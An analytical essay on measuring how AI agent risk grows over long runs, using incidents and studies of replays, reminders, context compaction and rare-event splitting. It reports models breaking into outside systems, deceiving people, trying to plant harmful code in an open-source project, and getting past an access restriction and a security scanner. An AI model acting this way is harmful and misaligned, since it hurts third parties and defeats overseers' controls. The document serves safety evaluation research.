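A tester who knows what triggers the harm can use shorter runs and could, for example, make the target disappear at action 10 instead of 486. Anthropic has since built simulated exercises whose only solution lies outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

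These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce, because another AI model steered each exercise and tried to provoke misbehavior. In every harmful run, the agent had also described its surroundings, this time correctly, as at least partly fake. A more basic problem is that someone has to think of a trigger before testing it. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no intended solution within its scope. A long run can reveal triggers that nobody thought of, such as a target that expires after a day.

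### Would the research model have stopped anyway?

In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop, because it was the newest of the three models and the only one that did. The company has since tested how typical that decision was by *replaying* the run. Researchers load the saved history up to a chosen action and let the model continue, while a second model simulates the computer systems' responses. They repeat this many times from the same point.

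The research model originally stopped its attack at action 1,238. In replays from that point, it stopped within 10 actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anthropic now says the original decision to stop may have been lucky.

The long-run meaning of 5.5 percent depends on how one block of 10 actions is related to the next. If the blocks are independent and equally likely to bring a stop, the chance of stopping within n blocks is

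1 − (1 − 0.055)^n

If each block of 10 actions has an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping the run, the chance that it stops is 43 percent within 100 actions and more than 99 percent within 1,000. If the blocks are fully correlated, a run that hasn't stopped in the first 10 actions never will, so the chance remains 5.5 percent. Anthropic describes both possibilities but says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The table adds an intermediate case where half of all continuations have an 11 percent chance of stopping in each block and the other half never stop.

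| Further actions | Independent blocks | Half never stop | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 43% | 34% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 5.5% |

This is the same difference as between agents A and B, except that the event is now a good one. A 10-action replay can't separate the three cases, however often the researchers repeat it. Longer replays would easily separate the first case from the last. In 100 replays of up to 100 actions each, the agent would stop in about 43 in the first case and five or six in the last. But the second model would have to simulate ten times as many responses, and the agent might detect the simulation.

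The other replays suggest that neither extreme is right, because the chance of stopping depends on what the agent has just seen. At action 1,238, it could see a real company's name. When the researchers replaced it with a fictitious company's name, the agent didn't stop in any replay. The 5.5 percent rate therefore applies to a particular moment, and the rate could be close to zero in a block where no such evidence turned up. The rest of the run fits this reading, since a constant rate of 5.5 percent per block from action 772 would have given the agent only a 7 percent chance of continuing until action 1,238.

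Anthropic also chose this moment because the agent had stopped there, so it may be one of the points in the run where stopping was most likely. But an agent that keeps attacking a real company will probably keep finding evidence that the company is real, and each new piece gives it another chance to stop.

The stopping rate also changed when the researchers inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning. All of the replays stopped when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and none did when it stated that the internet was simulated. With a neutral sentence, 14 percent stopped. If blocks are independent, that would raise the chance of stopping within 100 actions from 43 to 78 percent. Some of the difference between 5.5 and 14 percent may be noise, but extrapolating a short-run rate to 100 actions also magnifies any error in that rate.

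Eight other Claude models continued the same history. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 percent of replays, Mythos 5 in less than 1 percent and the other six in none. Opus 5 never stopped, although it is newer than Mythos 5, so these replays only partly support the July suggestion that newer models respond better.

Even the original run continued for another 91 actions after the attack stopped, so stopping the attack would not count as a safe stop in Bouke's model.

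### Reminders that lose their effect

The stopping calculation depends on whether an agent's past actions make it more likely to continue. Anthropic tested this with Mythos 5 by inserting a user message into the saved history, shortly before a harmful action. The message said that only systems named in the task were in scope and that the agent should not touch any others. The researchers varied how many turns of the agent's own activity separated the message from the start of the replay.

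| Turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 replays in each row. If so, the drop from 90 to 40 percent is well beyond chance, but the differences between 55, 45 and 40 percent could be due to chance, so the percentage could be leveling off at around 40 or still falling.

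In a regression for the hazard of *stopping*, "turns since the last reminder" would change at every step. The odds of stopping are about 13 times as high just after a reminder as they are three turns later. A model with only a column for "has received a reminder" would miss this difference. A test that always places the reminder just before the tempting step would also miss it, and would greatly overestimate the odds of stopping in a run of 2,000 actions with its instructions at the beginning.

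The reminder's age may not be what weakens it. The turns between the reminder and the replay apparently came from the original run, which had no reminder, so the edited history shows an agent that read an instruction to stay in scope and ignored it for up to three turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the agent's own continued activity overrides the instruction. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic.

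If momentum is the explanation, the 40 percent figure would apply only to the few agents that had already disregarded the reminder. In a live run, nine out of ten would stop as soon as they read it and never reach the third turn. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put a few turns of harmless, permitted work between the reminder and the temptation. The reminder would then be just as old, but the history would contain no disobedience.

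A later incident with the same model provides some indirect evidence. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run from just before the attack. They replaced the detailed history with the summary that compaction produces, edited the summary, and let the agent continue for up to 50 turns.

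Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay with 16 edits indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays. An explicit instruction prevented the attack in 88 percent of these longer replays, compared with 40 percent after three turns in Anthropic's experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that the summary contained no recent turns in which the agent had ignored the instruction. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including the wording and the task, and the agent may have decided whether to attack in the first few of the 50 turns.

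Anthropic also found signs of history dependence in Mythos 5's answers to questions. The researchers paused the PyPI run at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the agent acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 percent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and close to zero after the first compaction, at around action 870. It rose to about 40 percent after the second, at around action 1,690. Compaction removed a safety instruction in Yue's inbox run, but here the second compaction seems to have weakened a mistaken belief. A hazard model that includes compaction should therefore allow it to raise or lower the hazard.

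The agent was capable of recognizing much of the evidence that the system was real. When separate copies of Mythos 5 received the same computer responses one at a time, they judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the agent clearly identified about 1 percent that way.

But these answers don't measure hazards and may be a poor guide to them. In replays from action 67, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, while the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. It abandoned its original route only when told outright in a computer response that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays.

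### A working way to abandon the task

Anthropic also tried changing the research model's instructions. The new instructions allowed the agent to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible, as long as the agent used a specific command and gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where the agent found its target gone, it used the command within four turns every time. That would have ended the original run by about action 490, some 280 actions before the first attack on an outside system.

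The same option was less effective later in the run. In replays that began when the agent was considering whether the internet was real, more than 100 actions after it lost its target, it abandoned the task within 10 turns in only 40 percent of cases. That is still about seven times the rate without the option, when 5.5 percent stopped in the 10 turns after action 1,238. As with the reminders, though, the later replays start from a history that would rarely occur, because an agent with a working exit would almost always have left long before.

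In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 found that its target was unreachable and tried to end the task, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software prevented the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. Because the agent could not stop safely, it remained at risk of causing harm until it used up its token budget, and the harm occurred during that extra time.

Anthropic doesn't give results for the other two models with the exit option, and its likely effect on them is harder to judge. The new instructions applied when a fault had made the task impossible. Mythos 5 believed it had found a solution, and Opus 4.7's target was still running, so neither had an obvious fault to report.

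Training can also make an agent more willing to stop. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had a few early training tasks that were impossible by design and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained one version with these tasks and one without. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company now believes that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behavior. The two versions also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the tasks' effect on stopping. The comparison still suggests a drawback, since an agent that readily gives up on impossible tasks may also give up on difficult ones.

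### Limits of replaying from a saved history

Starting short tests from the middle of long runs is the method that Butler and Finelli considered hopeless for aircraft software, and Anthropic's replays show that it is practical for agents. They give a direct estimate of what an agent does after 1,238 actions without anyone having to repeat the first 1,238. But the risk per run also depends on how often agents get into such a state:

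risk from this state = chance of reaching it × chance of harm once there

Replays measure only the second factor, how often the model goes ahead once a run reaches a given point. If Mythos 5 goes ahead in 45 percent of replays from action 67, the risk this adds per run still depends on how many runs reach a similar point. It is 4.5 percent if one run in ten does and 0.045 percent if one in 1,000 does, and the replay data would be the same in both cases. Anthropic also chose the saved histories from runs that had gone wrong, so they don't represent what agents usually encounter after hundreds of actions.

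More replays don't solve this problem, because a thousand continuations of one history still count as one run when generalizing to other runs. The main experiments use only three histories, one from each incident.

Anthropic notes that some of the misbehavior in a replay may also come from the agent continuing harmful conduct already in the transcript. This matters most when a different model continues the run, because it starts from actions it might never have taken. Opus 5 almost never held back in replays from the point where the research model began attacking its neighbors, but always held back in replays from the point where Mythos 5 settled on its plan. Anthropic therefore treats simulations from scratch as a better guide to how newer models would behave.

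The simulated responses are another weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the comparison.

The rates depend on how the researchers score a replay, which they mostly leave to another language model. In Anthropic's five-turn replays from action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead about 45 percent of the time. In a separate comparison of models replayed from the same action, it went ahead on the next turn about 77 percent of the time. A longer window should give a higher figure, so the researchers must have counted different things in the two experiments. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the fading of the reminder, than in absolute rates, such as the 5.5 percent in the stopping calculation.

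Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from that investigation yet. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which METR published in October, is a separate review based solely on an Anthropic document from August. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can at least check that timeline.

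### Seven runs out of how many?

The apparent rate of these incidents depends on how many transcripts are searched. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six of the seven runs involved, or about one in 23,500. It missed the Opus 4.6 run, which Anthropic found in August. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, so the wider search lowered the apparent rate by a factor of nearly 3,000 without any change in the agents' behavior.

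Neither total is the number of runs at risk. The first counts runs in which Anthropic thought the agent *could* have reached the internet, and the second includes non-cyber tests, training tasks and the logs of subsidiary agents. An agent with no route to the internet could not have caused any of these incidents. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection and went on long enough, six incidents would be a rate of 0.6 percent. With only 100 such runs, the rate would be 6 percent.

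To estimate a hazard, an analyst would need the number of runs still in progress at each action, along with whether the internet was open and the task was still possible. A 20-action transcript provides no evidence about the hazard at action 1,800, and Opus 4.7's 1,807 actions within the exercise provide little. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give an agent with that record a 99.5 percent chance of getting through the next nine actions without harm. The harm came soon after, but this isn't evidence against the formula, because Anthropic found the run by looking for runs that went wrong.

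Four of the seven runs attempted the same exercise and attacked the same company, and all seven used tests from one outside supplier, so they provide much less information than seven unrelated failures would. The four runs may also have influenced one another, because the agent found accounts in the company's systems that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. A search for serious incidents also leaves out milder ones, such as an agent that settles on a harmful plan but runs out of time.

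UK AISI's tests have a much clearer denominator. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, all of which had internet access by design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21 percent. The tenth was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate would be about 11 to 35 percent.

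The runs were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. The 21 percent is therefore a risk per run for a hard hacking task with open internet access, no safeguards against misuse and, in some cases, faulty instructions. UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. The rate in deployment could be far lower, because ordinary users seldom ask for a cyberattack and the released models have safeguards that these tests switched off. Estimating that rate would require counting incidents and runs at risk in deployment.

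## OpenAI's long-running model: failures that shorter tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes several failures that the company found during limited internal use of a new model, after its usual pre-release tests had missed them. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and in May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In response to the failures, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from them, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows each run as a whole. It then restored limited access.

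### An hour to get past a restriction

When earlier models reached an access limit, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around the limit. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and took about an hour to find a weakness in the restrictions. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

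If a tester had ended every run half an hour after the model met the restriction, neither the old models nor the new one would have breached it. The test could still have shown the difference between them if it recorded, as Bouke recommends, in which runs the model had stopped and in which it was still trying.

The one-hour figure is weak evidence about timing. Even if the hazard is constant, a single breach after 60 minutes is compatible with an average time to breach of anywhere from 16 minutes to 40 hours. OpenAI also doesn't report how many other runs faced the same restriction without getting past it.

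In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's first attempt to access other systems' private solutions, and the model then found a way past the scanner. The model openly described what it was doing. OpenAI concludes that checking one action at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

OpenAI's models were also worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI says that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but it gives no figures, so we can't tell how quickly the models forget instructions or how long the new one remembers them.

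OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. It doesn't give the number or length of the runs, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the risk from this record. The record also covers only internal use. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in an evaluation, had ended a week before OpenAI published its account.

### Causes that a short test never reaches

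A harmful action can come late because the agent needs many tries to succeed, as in the hour-long search, or because it depends on an event that happens only in long runs. For example, the research model's target in the previous section disappeared after 24 hours, so one-hour runs would not have included that event, no matter how many were done.

Compaction is probably the most common cause of this second kind. Agents need it because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window* (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

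Whether a test reaches compaction depends on how much text the run produces and when the software starts compacting. *Slipstream* (2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) for some work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks. Other software compacts only when the context window is at least 90 percent full. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens per coding problem. Such totals usually count the whole history again at every turn. If this one does, and the history grows evenly, each turn adds about 675 tokens. The table shows when compaction would start at that rate.

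| Compaction starts at | Turns before the first compaction |
|---|---|
| 5,000–20,000 tokens | 7–30 |
| 50,000–100,000 tokens | 74–148 |
| 90% of a 400,000-token window | about 530 |
| 90% of a 1,000,000-token window | about 1,330 |

A 20-step test would usually end before the first compaction. An agent that reads long documents, or a large inbox like Yue's, would reach compaction much sooner.

### What the summaries leave out

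Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often real summaries omit an agent's instructions. In one task, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. Although the software's prompt asked for a summary that kept any constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

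A rule that drops out of one summary rarely comes back, because the agent writes each summary from the previous one. We can therefore treat the loss of a rule as an event and measure time in compactions. Each rule has about a 31 percent chance of being lost in the first compaction. If that rate stayed constant, an average of 2.9 of the three rules would be gone by the tenth compaction, compared with the actual 1.93.

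Differences between models probably explain much of this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The later averages may also come mainly from the models that compact most often, so part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 could be due to other models dropping out of the data.

The loss of the rules would not show up in an ordinary benchmark score. When Salle and colleagues made compaction more frequent, scores hardly changed for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge. The agents could reread their work from files, but not the rules, which existed only in the context. So even a long test can miss this problem if it scores only the finished work.

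Summaries also drop some kinds of user instructions more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions containing 269 instructions, the next summary dropped 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of those about what the agent should not do or touch. Salle and colleagues also cite COMPINT, an earlier test of mostly open-weight models, in which constraints such as not deleting emails before the user confirms survived only about 17 percent of the time.

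Losing a rule doesn't necessarily cause an agent to break it. In the program-building task, cheating began before the first compaction, so compaction can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause the rule to be lost, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat the rule in its summary.

### The Missing Boundary experiment

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed the limits on agents' authority to see what the agents would do without them. The 62 and 87 percent figures that Bouke cites come from this study. The agents did ordinary office and technical tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, the operator asked for a plan to undo a faulty software release, but told the agent not to carry it out and to wait for the release owner if a check failed.

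The researchers switched three factors on or off independently:

- pressure, such as an approaching deadline;
- a summary that kept the goal but left out the limits;
- a tool that made the forbidden action possible.

Every run had a permitted way to finish. Eight combinations, six kinds of task, five models and five repeats gave 1,200 runs. The simulator automatically recorded the event, defined as a forbidden action that took effect. Each cell in the table covers 300 runs.

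| | No forbidden action possible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in view | 0% | 9.3% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, since an agent can't do what the environment doesn't allow, so the real finding is in the second column. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49 to 61 percent when the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible.

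Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task with all three factors switched on. Agents went out of bounds in 62 percent of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30 to 92 percent depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the runs with the original limits in view throughout, agents stayed within them in all 250. That puts an upper limit of about 1.2 percent on the risk for these tasks and models, if the runs are independent. In the first set of tasks, though, agents broke the limits in 28 of 300 runs even when they could see them, so keeping the limits in view doesn't always work.

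The last comparison separates the effect of compaction from the effect of losing the limits. On four of the ten new tasks, the researchers also tried a summary that kept the limits, and none of 100 runs went out of bounds. When the summary left the limits out, 87 percent of runs on the same four tasks did. Those runs are among the earlier 250, and the four tasks are the ones with the highest rates. On the other six tasks, the rate was 45 percent.

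The 62 percent measures how readily agents take a drastic step without asking, which is not exactly disobedience, because the agents could no longer see their limits. In the software example, the summary included a goal and an available direct fix, but no instruction to wait. Estimating the risk per run would also require knowing how often real summaries drop the limits and how often a forbidden action then becomes possible. If a summary drops a limit 37 percent of the time, as in the coding sessions, and the agent then breaks it 62 percent of the time, the combined risk is 23 percent whenever the opportunity arises. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and tasks.

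Compaction normally happens late in a run, but Ying and colleagues brought it forward to test its effects quickly. In the software example, the agent broke the limit on its third turn. *Governance Decay* (2026) also brings compaction forward, but uses a tight word limit and lets a model decide what to leave out. Agents that refused a forbidden action while the rule was in view performed it after compaction. Both experiments require the researchers to know in advance what to look for.

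### How long deployed agents run

The safety tests in the earlier sections are mostly short. ForesightSafety-SAGE normally allows four turns and the waiting task 20 steps, and SafetyDrift's longest run has 25 steps. Capability tests can be much longer. Two of the benchmarks Salle and colleagues used allow six and ten hours.

Published figures for deployed agents are mostly in minutes or hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes, a cutoff that had been under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

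If the hazard per minute is constant, a 45-minute turn carries about as much risk as 60 median turns, and more if the hazard rises late in the turn. The figures are almost a year old and cover only interactive sessions. A session can contain many turns, and the agent's history carries over from one to the next, so compaction can happen even when every turn is short.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures the size of tasks by how long they would take a person. In May 2026, 70.2 percent of sampled individual users of its Codex agent made at least one request that a language model estimated would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 percent made one estimated to take more than eight hours. These figures don't show how long the agent worked or what share of all requests were this large.

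Even running time is a poor substitute for steps. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night when coding agents built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26 percent of that time, or about 3.8 hours. Each feature had a new agent, so only the session managing them lasted all night. If the hazard per action were the same, the hazard per hour would be much lower for that night than for one when the model worked continuously.

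Two agents can also take very different amounts of time to do the same work. In preliminary tests for *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes on program-building tasks and GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5, with similar results (65 and 61 percent of checks passed). Risk per task would reflect this difference in time, unlike risk per minute.

Heavy use can come from running many agents in parallel rather than from long runs. OpenAI reports that its heaviest internal users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor. Running more agents in parallel creates more chances for something to go wrong but provides little evidence about what happens late in a run.

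None of these publications gives how many runs reach each step or how many compactions those runs have been through, so an analyst can't use them to apply a hazard curve to deployment.

### Long runs and several budgets

OpenAI now argues that tests should match real runs in length as well as in the kind of work involved. The direct way is to do a few very long runs. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about how the hazard changes during a run, and the runs can reveal causes of failure that nobody thought of, as OpenAI's monitored internal use did. But the tasks and tools have to resemble those in deployment, and a few runs can detect only common failures. If 20 runs of 2,000 steps are all clean, the upper limit on the risk per run is still 14 percent.

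The tasks also have to be long enough to test the later steps. If 15 of the 20 runs finish by step 300, only five provide evidence about the last 1,700 steps. The 14 percent limit still holds for that mix of tasks, but not for tasks that always take 2,000 steps.

A cheaper approach is to test at several budgets, fit a curve and check its forecast against held-back results from a longer budget. The analyst should choose the curve before seeing those results, because otherwise it is easy to keep trying curves until one fits.

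In Tang and colleagues' 100 conversations with GPT-5.6 Terra, a constant hazard fitted to the first five turns forecasts no failures by turn 25, and one fitted to turns 6 to 10 forecasts 34. The actual number was 20. Holding back the results for turn 25 and comparing them with the forecasts would have shown that both were wrong.

A successful forecast is reassuring only up to about the length of the held-back runs. Agent C would pass a check at 500 steps, even though its hazard triples after that.

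If the agent doesn't know its budget, testers don't need separate runs at each length, because the first 20 steps of a 200-step run provide the same information as a 20-step run. If the agent does know its budget, its behavior in those steps can differ between the two runs, as the section on the Hugging Face incident explained. A tester can check for this by telling one group of agents that they have 20 steps and another that they have 200, then comparing their hazards over the first 20. Similar hazards would suggest that the stated budget has little effect on those early steps, though an agent might still behave differently near the end of the longer budget.

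### Multiplying the chances of separate stages

For rare failures, a tester can divide the path to harm into stages and start new runs from states saved at each stage. The method, called *multilevel splitting*, dates from 1951, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). Suppose that 10 percent of inbox runs go through a compaction that loses the instruction to wait. In 5 percent of those, the agent decides to delete messages without asking, and in 20 percent of those it succeeds. The risk by this route is

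0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

The tester first does 1,000 ordinary runs. In 100 of them the agent loses the instruction, and the tester saves the state of each at that moment. The tester then continues each saved state ten times, for another 1,000 runs, and in about 50 of these the agent decides to delete. Finally, the tester continues each of those 20 times from that decision, for a final 1,000 runs, about 200 of which end in a deletion.

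If all the continuations were independent, the estimate of 0.001 would have a standard error of about 18 percent of its value. Matching that precision by running the whole task from the start each time would take about 31,000 runs. The real advantage is smaller, because continuations from the same state share a history. If all 50 runs in which the agent decides to delete come from three or four of the original runs, the estimate depends heavily on what happened in those few.

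*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this method to simulated self-driving cars. The method discards the runs that stay furthest from breaking a traffic rule. It copies the others up to the moment they first come within a set threshold of breaking the rule, and simulates each copy onward from there. It then repeats these steps with a stricter threshold.

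If every run has to pass through each stage to reach the next, the product of stage probabilities is exact, for the same reason as the product rule for hazards, although the survey describes it as a Markov assumption. Restarting runs from a saved stage requires two assumptions. The saved states have to be a fair sample of how runs reach that stage, and a restored run has to behave as the original would have. Anthropic's replays don't meet the first condition, because Anthropic chose histories from runs that had gone wrong. Splitting can meet it by starting with ordinary runs and measuring how many reach each stage.

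Choosing the stages is difficult, and *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a poor design can ruin the estimate. The paper considers the chance of reaching a bad state before a safe one, which is close to the problem of an agent that may finish or stop before it causes harm. In SafetyDrift's data, many runs went straight from the mild level to a violation. A tester who multiplied only the chances of going from mild to critical and from critical to violated would miss nearly all of these runs. Similarly, in the inbox example, multiplying the stage probabilities leaves out every deletion that happens without compaction.

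Saving and restoring agents is already practical, at least in simulated environments. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, saves the files and matching conversation history after every turn, and can start several continuations from any saved turn. It forbids background programs, so everything that matters is in the files or the history. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves running programs for agents that use a browser, including the browser's memory. Its checks catch visible faults after a restart but can't prove that the restored state is identical, especially if outside services are involved.

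OpenAI met the same problem when it replayed a small set of its own cases to test the new monitor. The model didn't always take the same action again, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the environment perfectly. For splitting, which depends on continuations turning out differently, only the imperfect environment is a problem, because it can change the probabilities. In OpenAI's test, the monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity.

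Researchers have begun to use splitting on language models, though apparently not yet on whole agent runs:

- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits on a model's internal activations. The method returned fewer estimates of zero for rare behaviors, and was often more accurate than the alternatives when over- and underestimates counted equally.
- *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs no access to the model's internals. It moves through sets of prompts that lead to increasingly severe responses.
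- *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed, and learns the stages from data instead of relying on experts to define them.

In all three, the stages describe how close a prompt or response is to the rare behavior, not how far an agent has got through a task. We therefore can't infer from their results how well splitting would work over 2,000 steps, where each continuation may take hours and closeness to harm is harder to measure.

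*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) takes another approach. It samples from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then weights each result by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. This needs no saved states, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original is prone to. Long runs would make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product of the probability ratios for everything the model wrote. If the original model were 1 percent more likely than the altered one to produce each of 2,000 actions, that run would count about 440 million times as much as one that both models were equally likely to produce.
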